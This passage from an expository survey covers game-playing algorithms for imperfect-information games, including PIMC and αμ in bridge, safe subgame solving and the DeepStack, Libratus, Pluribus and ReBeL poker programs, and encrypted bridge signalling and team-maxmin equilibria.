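Cazenave and Ventos give an example with three worlds in which a defender can play either of two cards. After one card, declarer's front is {[0 1 1], [1 1 0]}. After the other, it is {[1 1 0], [1 0 1]}. The four combinations are:

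| Plan after first card | Plan after second card | Combined result |
|---|---|---|
| [0 1 1] | [1 1 0] | [0 1 0] |
| [0 1 1] | [1 0 1] | [0 0 1] |
| [1 1 0] | [1 1 0] | [1 1 0] |
| [1 1 0] | [1 0 1] | [1 0 0] |

The vector [1 1 0] dominates [0 1 0] and [1 0 0], so the front is {[1 1 0], [0 0 1]}. If the worlds are equally likely, declarer's best plan wins two times in three. PIMC would score the position as a certain win, because declarer has a winning reply to either card in each world considered separately.

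αμ looks ahead a set number of declarer's moves, M, and then uses an open-card solver to fill in the vectors. With M = 1 it is the same as PIMC. Given enough time to reach the end of the deal and a complete set of worlds, it removes both strategy fusion and non-locality, on the assumption that the defenders see every card. It also values information within its horizon, since declarer can choose different continuations after different plays by the defenders. Beyond the horizon, it makes PIMC's assumption that declarer will know everything.

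Looking further ahead can only lower the estimate for a move, because it removes choices that depended on seeing the cards. The algorithm can therefore stop as soon as a move scores as well as the best move did in the previous, shallower search. With 20 worlds, this and other shortcuts reduced the time for M = 3 from 18.7 seconds per card to 1.2, compared with about 0.1 for PIMC.

Cazenave and Ventos tested αμ only as declarer in three no-trumps, a contract to take nine tricks, against two PIMC defenders. They used 500 deals and excluded those that PIMC nearly always won or lost. The table shows the percentage of contracts made.

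| Cards in the deal | Worlds sampled | PIMC (M = 1) | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 20 | 60.2% | 63.0% | 62.0% |
| 52 | 40 | 62.4% | 62.4% | 63.2% |
| 36 | 20 | 46.4% | 47.8% | 48.2% |

The largest gain, 2.8 percentage points, is 14 extra contracts in 500. Doubling PIMC's worlds from 20 to 40 alone gained 11 contracts. αμ chose a different card from PIMC in at most 3 per cent of its plays, which is consistent with Long and colleagues' finding that PIMC loses little in trick-taking games.

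αμ assumes that the defenders see all the cards, so it assigns no value to deceiving them. In the earlier example, it values the king of spades no more highly than PIMC does. Cazenave and Ventos left exploiting what the defenders do not know to future work.

### Forced wins and the NooK match

Stefan Edelkamp's paranoia search for Skat finds certain wins by assuming that the opponents see all the cards. After a few tricks, it looks for a card that leads to a win in every world still possible, however the opponents play. Such a plan avoids strategy fusion because it uses the same play in all the worlds that the player cannot tell apart. It also needs no secrecy, since it would win even with the player's hand face up. When no plan wins in every world, an approximate version looks for one that wins in most of them. Edelkamp developed variants for the soloist and for the defenders.

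The best-known result for a bridge program came in March 2022, when NukkAI, the French company where Ventos worked, matched its program NooK against eight bridge champions in Paris. NooK and each champion separately played the same deals against the same computer defenders, and NooK scored better in 67 of 80 sets of ten deals. The match tested only declarer's card play, not bidding or defence.

NooK was therefore better than the champions at making contracts against those defenders, who were much weaker than human experts. Declarer is also the only player in bridge with no partner to inform, because dummy's cards are on the table. The match did not test how well NooK would bid or defend, or how it would fare against experts who were trying to work out its hand.

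### Postponing the open-card solver

Arjonilla and colleagues made a simpler change to PIMC. Their program, EPIMC, plays several random moves in each sampled world before estimating the result as if all the information were visible. From these samples it builds a small game of depth d, which it solves with a method that respects information sets, such as CFR+. With d = 1, EPIMC is ordinary PIMC. They proved that a greater depth never increases the number of information sets with strategy fusion, and that in a finite game some depth removes strategy fusion.

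A version of rock-paper-scissors illustrates the problem. The first player can leave and lose 0.6 points, or secretly choose rock, paper or scissors. The second player then chooses without seeing the first choice, and the winner gains one point from the loser. PIMC assumes that the second player will see the choice and always beat it, so it values staying at −1 and chooses to leave. EPIMC accounts for the secrecy if its search extends past the second player's move, because that player then has to use the same strategy against all three choices. CFR+ then finds that both players should choose at random, which gives an average of 0, so the first player should stay.

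The program played 500 games at each setting against a PIMC program that had one second per move. In dark chess, where players see only the opposing pieces they could capture, the program with 100 seconds per move won about 80 per cent of games at depth 3 and 65 per cent at depth 2. It won only 45 per cent at depth 1, which shows that extra time alone did not help. With 1,000 seconds per move at depth 3, it won nearly every game of dark chess and of dark hex, a board game in which players cannot see each other's pieces. Both games used small four-by-four boards, and the program made its estimates by random play instead of with an exact solver.

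Arjonilla and colleagues found that greater depth brought no improvement in the one card game they tried, a two-player trick-taking game with eight cards each. They attribute this to the game's open play. Both players see each card as it is played, while many moves in dark chess and dark hex are secret.

Another reason EPIMC should help less with concealment in card games is that it samples only worlds consistent with the program's information, all of which contain its real hand. The simulated opponent may be unsure which secret moves the program has made since the search began, as in rock-paper-scissors, but not which cards the program was dealt. In poker, bridge and Skat, those cards are the main secret. To measure the value of hiding them, a search must also include other hands that the program's opponents think it might hold.

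## Poker search that tracks what both sides believe, 2017–2023

Texas hold'em has only 1,326 possible private hands, so at every decision a program can consider every hand its opponents think it might hold. Between 2017 and 2023, several programs searched this way during play, and four of them beat professionals at no-limit hold'em, in which a player can bet any amount up to their whole stack.

The two-player no-limit game has more than 10^160 decision points, too many for a program to compute a complete strategy in advance, as Cepheus did for the limit game. Earlier programs solved a small abstraction of the game and treated each bet as the nearest size in that abstraction. One of them, Claudico, lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/g in 2015. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) also reports results from local best response, a test that looks for profitable replies to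 a strategy without searching the whole game. Three leading programs lost between 3,302 and 4,675 mbb/g to it, whereas a player who folds every hand loses only 750.

### Why a position cannot be solved alone

A chess program can search from the current position and ignore how the game got there. A poker program that considered only its own two cards when searching would soon give them away, because opponents could learn to fold whenever it made the bets it kept for its best hands. The program has to decide what it would do with every hand it could hold, then follow the decision for the hand it has.

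It also has to allow for every hand the opponent could hold. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a coin game to show why. Only the first player sees how a fair coin lands. That player can either sell the coin, which earns $0.50 if it landed heads and loses $0.50 if it landed tails, or play. If the first player plays, the second guesses how the coin landed, winning $1 from the first player if right and losing $1 if wrong.

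Let q be the probability that the second player guesses heads. Playing then earns the first player 1 − 2q with heads and 2q − 1 with tails. The second player's best strategy is q = 1/4, which makes these amounts $0.50 and −$0.50, the same as for selling, so the first player averages zero. If heads and tails swapped selling prices, the best q would be 3/4, even though the guessing game itself would be unchanged.

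Suppose the second player starts with a rough strategy for the whole game, which poker researchers call a *blueprint*. In this blueprint, the first player plays three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. The second player guesses heads half the time and tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits $1. The first player's best reply is to always sell on heads and always play on tails, which earns an average of $0.50.

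The second player might try to improve by solving the guessing game again during play. By Bayes' rule, if the first player follows the blueprint, the probability of heads after a decision to play is

(3/4) / (3/4 + 1/2) = 3/5

so the second player should always guess heads. But a first player who still sells every head and plays every tail now averages $0.75. The new strategy is worse than the blueprint because it relies on a belief that the first player can falsify by changing strategy. Brown and Sandholm call this *unsafe* subgame solving.

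### Holding the opponent's alternatives fixed

A safe method gives the opponent a choice instead of assuming a range. The program solves an enlarged game in which the coin lands heads or tails with equal probability. The first player can then enter the guessing game or take a fixed payment, equal to what playing would earn against the blueprint. These payments are $0 for heads and $0.50 for tails. The second player looks for a strategy that makes entering no better than taking the payment:

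1 − 2q ≤ 0 and 2q − 1 ≤ 0.5

Any q between 1/2 and 3/4 satisfies both conditions. The first player then cannot earn more than they could against the blueprint, whatever they did earlier.

This method can still be too cautious. A first player with heads who plays for $0 gives up the $0.50 from selling. Brown and Sandholm call this difference a gift and add it to the payment for heads. The first condition becomes 1 − 2q ≤ 0.5, so q can be as low as 1/4, its best value. If the same mistake can lead to several positions, the gift has to be divided among them. Otherwise the opponent could gain more in total than the mistake cost.

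Another option is to replace the blueprint's payments with estimates of what the opponent would earn against the best possible strategy for the subgame. In the coin game the correct payments are $0.50 and −$0.50, which leave only q = 1/4. If the estimates are wrong, the new strategy may be more exploitable than the blueprint. For a version of this method, however, Brown and Sandholm proved that if no estimate is wrong by more than Δ, exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest level achievable by changing only the subgames.

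| Second player's method | Probability of guessing heads | Most the first player can average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2, with 1/4 forfeits | $0.50 |
| Unsafe solving | 1 | $0.75 |
| Safe solving with blueprint payments | 1/2 to 3/4 | $0.25 to $0.50 |
| Safe solving with the gift added | 1/4 to 3/4 | $0 to $0.50 |
| Safe solving with correct estimates | 1/4 | $0 |

The ranges in the table leave out strategies that forfeit.

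Brown and Sandholm then tested the methods in a shortened no-limit hold'em game that ends after the flop, where they could calculate exploitability exactly. The blueprints sorted flop hands into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 buckets. The table gives exploitability in mbb/g.

| Method | 200 buckets | 2,000 buckets | 30,000 buckets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint only | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
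| Safe solving with blueprint payments | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Estimates with gifts and an allowance for errors | 49.1 | 37.2 | 8.8 |

Unsafe solving did well with the two coarser blueprints but made the finest one almost ten times as exploitable. The method in the last row did best with all three, although it lacks part of the theoretical guarantee.

### DeepStack

DeepStack, by a group from the University of Alberta and two universities in Prague, solves part of the game again at every decision and never stores a complete strategy. Between decisions it keeps two lists. One is its own range. The other gives a counterfactual value for each hand the opponent might hold, which is a limit on how much the opponent can expect to win from this position with that hand. To act, DeepStack takes four steps:

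1. Build a game tree from the current public position, usually to the end of the betting round. The tree allows folding, calling, two or three sizes of bet, and betting the whole stack.
2. Solve the tree with at least 1,000 iterations of a form of CFR. For each hand, the opponent can enter the tree or take the stored value, like the first player in the enlarged coin game.
3. At the edge of the tree, give both players' current ranges to a neural network, which estimates the value of every hand. Repeat this on each iteration, because the ranges change.
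4. Choose an action at random, using the probabilities for the hand DeepStack actually holds.

DeepStack then updates its range by Bayes' rule and replaces the opponent's values with those it calculated for the chosen action. When the dealer turns up a card, DeepStack removes from its range the hands that the card makes impossible and takes the opponent's values from its last solution. It discards that solution before it acts again.

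When the opponent acts, DeepStack changes neither list, so it does not need a model of how this opponent bets with each hand. The solver works out which of the opponent's hands would gain by entering the position and prepares for those. At the start of a betting round, when the tree is largest, DeepStack does use an estimate of the opponent's range from its previous solution to speed up the calculation. If DeepStack acts first and the estimate is wrong, the safety guarantee no longer holds.

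The network has to take ranges as input because a position with hidden information has no fixed value. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which any win or loss involving scissors counts double. The best strategy is to play rock 40 per cent of the time, paper 40 per cent and scissors 20 per cent. Against an opponent who does this, all three choices average zero. A search that looked one move ahead and used those values would rate the choices equally, and might always play rock. The opponent could then always play paper, which would make rock worth −1, so the value of rock depends on how often the player chooses it.

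Moravčík and colleagues trained the main networks on ten million random positions from the turn and one million from the flop, with random pots and ranges. Solving the turn positions alone took more than 175 years of processor time. They proved that if the network's error is below ε and each search runs T iterations of CFR, DeepStack's exploitability is less than

k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ depend only on the game. The proof requires a tree with every legal bet. DeepStack includes only a few of them, so that it can act within about five seconds on a single graphics card, and the guarantee no longer applies.

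In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. DeepStack won 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g), with a 95 per cent confidence interval of ±220. A method called AIVAT then estimated how much the cards and the program's own random choices affected each result, and subtracted that effect. The correction averages zero, so it doesn't favour either side. It lowered the estimate to 486 mbb/g and narrowed the interval to ±40. AIVAT reduced the standard deviation by 85 per cent, about the same reduction in uncertainty as playing 44 times as many hands.

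Only eleven players finished the 3,000 hands the organisers had asked for, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. The exception, Martin Sturc, finished 515 mbb/g ahead in chips, but by AIVAT's estimate he would have lost 70 with average luck. Local best response lost at least 350 mbb/g to DeepStack, so it found none of the large weaknesses of earlier programs. A more thorough search might still find weaknesses that it missed.

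### Libratus

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University developed Libratus at the same time. It computes a blueprint strategy in advance, solves later positions again during play, and repairs the blueprint overnight. The blueprint treats every hand separately in the first two betting rounds. It groups 55 million possible hands into 2.5 million buckets in the third round, and 2.4 billion into 1.25 million in the fourth. Libratus usually plays the first two rounds directly from the blueprint. After that, it uses the blueprint mainly to estimate what each of the opponent's hands is worth.

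From the third round on, Libratus solves the rest of the hand without grouping any cards, using safe solving with estimates and gifts. In *Superhuman AI for heads-up no-limit poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) give the example of the two of spades and seven of hearts, which an opponent should fold at once. Libratus can let the opponent earn slightly more with these cards late in the game, as long as playing them that far remains a mistake, and concentrate on hands the opponent is more likely to hold. When it first reaches the third round, however, it solves unsafely, because this often works well and requires less stored information.

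If the opponent bets an amount not in the current tree, Libratus solves a new subgame that includes that exact bet. For each hand the opponent could hold, the alternative payment is the most they could have earned with a bet already in the tree, so they should gain nothing by betting outside it. Libratus also varies its own bet sizes from hand to hand, so opponents have to keep adjusting.

In the first two rounds Libratus still rounded unusual bets to a nearby size, and its human opponents looked for sizes it handled badly. Each day the program identified the first-round bets they used most that were also furthest from any size in the blueprint. It computed replies overnight and added those ready by morning. Libratus used the humans' bets to choose which parts of its strategy to improve, not to exploit their habits, so the repairs were good against any opponent.

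Libratus's blueprint, without any solving during play, lost to Baby Tartanian8, the previous leading program, by 8 ± 15 mbb/g. With nested solving, Libratus beat the same program by 63 ± 28 mbb/g (both are 95 per cent intervals). In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the two-player game, who shared a $200,000 prize according to their results. It won by 147 mbb/g (p = 0.0002) and finished ahead of each of them.

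DeepStack's larger margin does not show that it was stronger. Brown and Sandholm point out that its opponents were not specialists in two-player poker and that it had never been shown to beat the best earlier programs.

### Pluribus and six players

In six-player poker, as in the three-player card game described earlier, an equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing. In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm therefore designed their program, Pluribus, to beat professionals in practice rather than to reach an equilibrium.

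Solving to the end of the hand, as Libratus did, would take too long with six players, and a network like DeepStack's would take a great deal of computation to train. Pluribus instead uses a method that Brown, Sandholm and Amos introduced for two players. Where the search stops, each remaining player chooses one of four strategies for the rest of the hand: the blueprint, or a version of it biased toward folding, toward calling or toward raising. Players must make the same choice in all positions they cannot tell apart.

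In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose the opponent can choose "always rock", "always paper" or "always scissors" at the edge of the search. Playing rock every time now loses to "always paper", and the solver finds the 40–40–20 mixture. Even a few strategies can give the opponent many options because it chooses separately at each information set. Ten strategies and 100 information sets give 10^100 combinations. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) shows that this method and DeepStack's are special cases of one theory, and reports that such searches also work in games other than poker.

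Pluribus tracks how likely it would have been to reach the current position with each possible hand. It calculates a strategy for all of these hands, then follows the one for the hand it holds. Computing its blueprint strategy took eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at cloud prices. During play, the program ran on two processors.

In the first of two experiments, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals, chosen each day from a pool of thirteen. After AIVAT reduced the variance, its win rate was 48 mbb/g with a standard error of 25. Brown and Sandholm's one-tailed test gave p = 0.028, but a two-tailed test would have narrowly missed significance at the 5 per cent level. The professionals kept the same aliases throughout, so they could study each other's habits. Pluribus still won at a fairly steady rate, which suggests that they did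 not find a weakness.

In the second experiment, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The copies won an average of 32 mbb/g with a standard error of 15, again after AIVAT adjustment. Elias's loss was statistically significant on its own, but Ferguson's was not. The copies could not collude because each followed a fixed strategy and had no information about who its opponents were.

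### Public belief states

DeepStack learned from random positions, and Libratus and Pluribus learned their blueprints without search. In chess and Go, AlphaZero had done better by searching during its practice games and learning from the results. That method requires positions with definite values, which a poker position lacks if it consists only of cards and bets. A *public belief state* has a definite value because it combines the public history with every player's range, computed from known strategies.

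*Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) explains the idea with a game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee can see the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of taking each action with each possible card. The referee looks at the player's card and picks an action at random, using the probabilities announced for that card. Everyone can then update both players' ranges by Bayes' rule.

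In Kuhn's three-card game, for example, the first player might announce a plan to bet with one sixth of jacks, no queens and half of kings. If the referee bets, everyone knows that the first player's range is one quarter jacks and three quarters kings.

The game with the referee is strategically the same as the original, provided everyone knows the strategies, but no player has private information. A position consists of the public actions and 104 probabilities, one for each combination of card and player. A move consists of 156 probabilities, one for each combination of card and action. In a two-player zero-sum game, every such position has a definite value, which a network can learn.

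The concept comes from research on teams whose members have different information but share the same payoff. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes a theorem that, under certain conditions, the team's problem can be treated as that of a single imaginary coordinator who makes all the team's decisions.

### ReBeL and Student of Games

Brown, Bakhtin and their colleagues at Facebook used public belief states in a program called ReBeL. It learns by playing against itself, repeating four steps until the end of each game:

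1. Build a tree a few moves deep from the current public belief state.
2. Solve it with CFR, using the value network at the edge of the tree. On every iteration, give the network the ranges that follow from the current strategies.
3. Add the average value of each hand at the start of the tree to the network's training data.
4. Stop at the strategies from a randomly chosen iteration, use them to pick a position at the edge of the tree, and continue from there.

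The network therefore trains on ranges that occur during search. Brown and colleagues compare DeepStack's random training positions to learning Go by placing stones on the board at random. They tested both kinds of training in a version of hold'em where betting starts on the turn. A network trained on random ranges learned nothing useful, while one trained through self-play matched the exploitability of the strategy CFR produces after about 125 iterations on the full game.

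ReBeL has no access to a real opponent's strategy, so the public belief state is uncertain. Assuming that the opponent plays the strategy ReBeL calculated for them would be unsafe. In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, for example, a solver might stop with the first player choosing rock 40.01 per cent of the time and paper 39.99 per cent. The second player's best reply to that is always paper, which the first player could beat every time with scissors.

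ReBeL avoids this by stopping at a random iteration during real games too, and assuming that both players use the strategies from that iteration. It may play "always rock" one time and "always paper" another. An opponent who knows the algorithm but not which iteration it stopped at faces the average of these strategies, which is close to equilibrium if the value network is accurate.

ReBeL beat two former champion programs, Baby Tartanian8 by 9 mbb/g (standard error 4) and Slumbot by 45 (standard error 5). It also played 7,500 hands against Dong Kim, who had done best of the four specialists against Libratus. ReBeL won by 165 mbb/g (standard error 69) after variance reduction with AIVAT. Libratus had beaten Kim by 29 (standard error about 78), so the two results do not clearly show which program is stronger.

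*Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) applied one algorithm to poker, chess, Go and the board game Scotland Yard. It replaced the fixed tree with one that grows during the search. The program alternates between updating regrets throughout the tree and running simulations that add promising new positions. In chess and Go each player has only one possible information state, so the ranges are trivial and the same search works. Like DeepStack, the program stays safe by keeping the opponent's values from one search to the next.

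Student of Games beat a 2019 version of Slumbot by 7 ± 3 mbb/g over 3.1 million hands (95 per cent confidence interval, after AIVAT variance reduction). In Scotland Yard it won 55 per cent of games against PimBot, the strongest earlier program, which samples possible positions and searches them much as PIMC does. It did so with 400 simulations per search, although PimBot used ten million. The general method was weaker in games with no hidden information, and won only two of 400 games of Go against AlphaZero.

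The table lists the main poker results. For DeepStack and Student of Games, the standard error is about half the ± figure of the 95 per cent interval.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Win rate (mbb/g) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack | 33 professionals, one at a time | 44,852 | 486 | about 20 |
| Libratus | 4 specialists, one at a time | 120,000 | 147 | 39 |
| Pluribus | 5 professionals at the table | 10,000 | 48 | 25 |
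| Five copies of Pluribus | 1 professional at the table | 10,000 | 32 | 15 |
| ReBeL | Dong Kim | 7,500 | 165 | 69 |
| Student of Games | Slumbot (2019) | 3.1 million | 7 | about 1.5 |

### Why the hands must fit in a list

All these programs keep a number for every hand a player might hold, which in hold'em means at most 1,326 numbers per player. The list has to include every hand consistent with the public information, even hands one player can rule out by looking at their own cards, because the other players cannot rule them out. This makes the list much longer in bridge and Skat.

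| Game and moment | Possible hands for one player, from public information |
|---|---|
| Hold'em, after the deal | 1,326 |
| Skat, after the deal | 64,512,240 |
| Bridge, during the auction | 635,013,559,600 |
| Bridge, declarer's hand once dummy is face up | 5,414,950,296 |
| Bridge, each hidden hand with five tricks left | 3,003 |
| Bridge, each hidden hand with four tricks left | 495 |

At four bytes per number, one hold'em range takes about five kilobytes, while one bridge range during the auction takes about 2.5 terabytes. The search would need new ranges for every position at the edge of its tree on every iteration. After picking up the skat, a Skat soloist is harder to represent than the table suggests, because their private information includes the original skat and the discards.

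Grouping similar hands solves only part of the problem. DeepStack's network sorts hands into 1,000 clusters, but the solver around it still keeps a separate value for each hand. In the last few tricks of a bridge deal, the lists of possible hands are short enough for this kind of search, but by then the auction and most of the play have revealed much of what a player might want to hide.

Brown and colleagues wrote that ReBeL's main limitation is the growth of its network's input, for example in Recon Chess, where players know little about each other's pieces. Schmid and colleagues likewise wrote that listing every information state can be "prohibitively expensive", and suggested having a learned model generate a sample of possible positions instead. Other researchers have worked on search methods that don't use a list of beliefs.

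## Informing a bridge partner while the opponents listen, 1980s–2026

Unlike a poker player, a bridge player has a partner to inform, and can do so only through bids and cards that the opponents also see. The laws also bar the pair from agreeing on a private code. Law 40, *Partnership Understandings*, requires partners to make their agreements available to the opponents and to exchange information only through the calls, plays and conditions of the current deal. The English Bridge Union's *Blue Book* (2024) extends this disclosure to the defenders' cards by requiring each pair's system card, a written summary of its methods, to explain all its leads, signals and discards.

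### A signal that can help either side

Defenders often signal how many cards they hold in a suit by playing a high card first from an even number and a low card first from an odd number. Suppose the contract is in no trumps, and dummy has K-Q-10-2 of diamonds and no high cards in the other suits. Declarer leads the three, West plays the six and dummy plays the king. East, who holds 8-5, doesn't know whether West or declarer has the ace.

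| Layout | Dummy | Declarer | West | East |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West has the ace | K-Q-10-2 | J-4-3 | A-9-7-6 | 8-5 |
| Declarer has the ace | K-Q-10-2 | A-4-3 | J-9-7-6 | 8-5 |

If West has the ace, East should play the eight. West can see eight diamonds, so if East has two, declarer has three. West then keeps the ace until the third round, when declarer plays their last diamond and can no longer reach dummy. Declarer makes two diamond tricks, but would make three if West took the ace a round earlier.

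If declarer has the ace, the defenders lose a trick by playing the same eight. Declarer leads the two from dummy to the ace, and East plays the five. Declarer then leads the four towards dummy's Q-10, and West, who has played the six and seven, plays the nine. The jack is the only diamond still unseen. East has eleven unseen cards and West has ten, so without a signal the odds would be 11 to 10 that East has the jack. Declarer would then play the queen, and West's jack would later win a trick. But East's eight showed an even number of diamonds, so West must have the jack. Declarer plays the ten and makes all four tricks.

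East may play the five first to mislead declarer. Law 40 allows players to depart from their agreements if their partners have no more reason than the opponents to expect the departure. But if West has the ace, the five misleads West too.

### Encrypted bids and signals

In 1981 the mathematician Peter Winkler published a series of articles on sending messages that opponents could not read even if they knew the whole method. In *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence Part I*, he argued that the laws do not oblige players to reveal what they deduce from their own cards. Partners can therefore use such a deduction as a *key*, a shared secret that determines what a later message means.

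He illustrated this with a king, queen and jack, one dealt to each of two partners and an opponent. If the opponent has revealed the jack, one partner can announce, "The answer is yes if I hold the king, and no if I hold the queen." The other partner knows which card the first holds, but the opponent doesn't. If the opponent has revealed nothing, the partners can try to create a key. One says they hold either the king or the queen, and the other replies, "So do I." If the other partner has the jack, the partners have no key and do not send the message.

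In bridge, the usual key is the location of the top trumps. Winkler, in *My Night at the Cryppie Club*, a short story from the same year, gives this deal:

| Player | Spades | Hearts | Diamonds | Clubs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, who opens the bidding | Q-10-8-7-2 | A-Q-J-3-2 | A | J-10 |
| West | A-K-6-4 | 10-6-5 | K-Q-6-4 | 7-6 |
| South, who leads | 5 | K-8-7-4 | J-7-5-3 | Q-9-5-2 |
| North | J-9-3 | 9 | 10-9-8-2 | A-K-8-4-3 |

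East opens one spade. West replies three no-trumps, which by agreement shows a strong hand with spade support and two of the three top spades. East then bids four diamonds, asking whether West can stop the opponents from taking the first two tricks in one suit. That suit depends on which top spade East holds, with the ace meaning diamonds, the king hearts and the queen clubs. West has the ace and king of spades, so East must have the queen and be asking about clubs. West bids four spades to answer no, and everyone passes.

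East and West explain all of this when South asks, but South does not know which top spade East has, so the weak suit could be any of the other three. South leads a trump, and East takes twelve tricks. A club lead would have given North and South the first two.

Winkler acknowledged that encryption is useless against an opponent who guesses correctly. The key may also fail if an opponent holds one of the cards it depends on, and dummy's cards usually expose the key once they are visible. In *Cryptological Techniques in Bidding and Defence Part II*, Winkler also described partners who would use an early key to choose between two complete bidding systems, though he did not think this was practical yet.

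His work led computer scientists to ask when a random deal can always provide a key. *Secret Bit Transmission Using a Random Deal of Cards* (Fischer, Paterson and Rackoff, 1990) describes a method for two partners who can talk freely while an eavesdropper listens. One partner names two cards, one they hold and one they don't, without saying which is which. If the other partner holds the second card, the two cards form a key. Otherwise the partners reveal where both cards are and try again with the remaining cards.

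The partners can always find a key by taking turns sensibly if together they hold at least two more cards than the eavesdropper. Bridge partners hold 26 cards and so do their opponents, so this guarantee would not cover them even if bidding did not limit what they can say. No method can always work in Winkler's three-card game. Fischer and colleagues proved that no method always succeeds when the probability that two hands dealt from separate packs share a card is below 1/2, and for one-card hands from three-card packs it is 1/3.

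Defenders can find keys more easily because they can count a suit. Suppose that in the diamond example declarer has shown exactly four hearts in the auction, and dummy has two. The defenders have the other seven, so each can work out which of them has more. They have agreed that the defender with more hearts signals normally and the other reverses the meaning of high and low. West can still read East's eight. Declarer knows the agreement but not how the hearts divide, and without other evidence will place the jack correctly only about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent with ordinary signals and 52 per cent with none.

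### How the authorities responded

Encrypted signals are signals that declarer cannot read because only the defenders have the key. The World Bridge Federation (WBF) had banned them by the time of its 2000 systems policy, and its 2023 policy still does (WBF, 2023). The American Contract Bridge League, under its convention charts in force from June 2025, bans them on leads, when following suit and on discards (ACBL, 2025).

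The ACBL's definition covers only signals in which the meaning of high and low depends on the defenders' private information. Defenders may still use that information to decide what kind of signal to give. For example, when dummy has a long suit and no other way in, the defender without the ace may show length while the defender with the ace signals something else.

Neither organisation's list of prohibited bids mentions encrypted bidding. In *Encrypted bidding* (DinDIP, 2010), a discussion on a bridge forum, a tournament director wrote that it was legal in England and Wales. A player who had used it replied that other regulations made it hard to establish a key often enough for the method to be useful. Fischer and colleagues report that Great Britain had earlier turned down one of Winkler's conventions for tournaments.

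The ban on encrypted signals may be partly due to inertia. In another forum discussion, *Encrypted signal?*, a long-serving member of the English laws committee wrote that nobody had applied to use one in all that time.

### Team-maxmin equilibrium

The duty to disclose agreements resembles the assumption behind a maxmin strategy, which a player chooses as though the opponent will know it. In 1997 Bernhard von Stengel and Daphne Koller, two of the inventors of the sequence form, applied this idea to a team with a common payoff and a single opponent. A *team-maxmin equilibrium* gives the team the most it can guarantee when its members cannot coordinate their random choices:

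V = max over x₁, x₂ of min over y of u(x₁, x₂, y)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the partners' separate mixed strategies, y is the opponent's strategy and u is the team's expected payoff.

In a simple example, two partners each secretly choose red or black while an opponent names a colour. The partners score 1 if they match and the opponent named the other colour, and 0 otherwise. If they independently choose red with probabilities p and q, their expected score is at least the smaller of pq and (1 − p)(1 − q).

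| Partners' method | Guaranteed average |
|---|---|
| Both always choose red | 0 |
| Each tosses a separate coin | 1/4 |
| Both follow one secret coin toss | 1/2 |

If both partners always choose red and the opponent always names red, nobody can gain by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which the team wins nothing. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (2023), a team-maxmin equilibrium is at least as good for the team as any other equilibrium, and others can be far worse.

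With a shared coin, the partners can choose a probability for each *pair* of plans, and the best result is a *team-maxmin equilibrium with correlation*. The minimax theorem then holds. It fails with separate coins, because partners who commit first can guarantee only 1/4, while an opponent who commits first can't hold them below 1/2.

*Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games* (2017) distinguishes coordination before play from communication during it. Bridge law bars partners from sharing a secret coin toss before the deal, and their communication during the auction is public. An encrypted bid gets around both limits by using the cards as the source of shared secret randomness.

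Finding these equilibria is harder than solving a two-player game because the payoff contains products of probabilities, such as pq. The sequence form removed the products of one player's successive probabilities, but products appear again when two partners randomise separately. The equilibrium probabilities may then be irrational. If matching on red scored 2 instead of 1 in the colour game, each partner should choose red with probability √2 − 1, or about 41 per cent.

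According to *Team-maxmin equilibrium* (2016), finding a team-maxmin equilibrium is FNP-hard. An efficient method for it would also efficiently solve every problem whose answers a computer can check quickly, and most theorists doubt that such a method exists. Shared randomness removes the products of the teammates' probabilities from the calculation but leaves a huge number of pairs of plans. For games between two teams, Carminati and colleagues proved that the problem is Δ₂ᴾ-complete with shared randomness and Σ₂ᴾ-complete without it. Σ₂ᴾ contains Δ₂ᴾ, and theorists generally believe it is larger.

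### Programs that learned to bid

Learned bidding systems start from records of earlier auctions or from random bids and improve through practice, rather than computing these equilibria. They are usually tested against WBridge5, a free program that won the computer championship six times between 2005 and 2018. These tests measure bidding, which NooK's 2022 match against human champions left out.

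In *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yeh and Lin (2016) trained networks for auctions of up to five bids in which the opponents always passed. The networks reached better contracts than WBridge5, but withholding information had no benefit because the opponents never acted on it. In *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks*, Rong, Qin and An (2019) allowed the opponents to bid. They trained one network to estimate the hidden hands and another to bid, first on expert records and then by self-play against a pool of earlier versions.

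Practice alone can leave partners stuck with a poor convention, since a new meaning for a bid helps only if both of them adopt it. Tian, Gong and Jiang (2020), in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*, therefore searched for changes to both partners' strategies at once. If the team changes its strategy from σ to σ′, its expected result changes by

u(σ′) − u(σ) = Σ π′(h) × [Σ σ′(a | h) × v(h, a) − v(h)]

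The outer sum runs over the states h where a team member acts, and the inner sum over the actions a available there. π′(h) is the probability of reaching h with the new strategy. Both v(h), the value of h, and v(h, a), the value of taking action a at h, assume that the team uses the old strategy afterwards. The bracket is zero wherever the two strategies agree, so the search can ignore those states.

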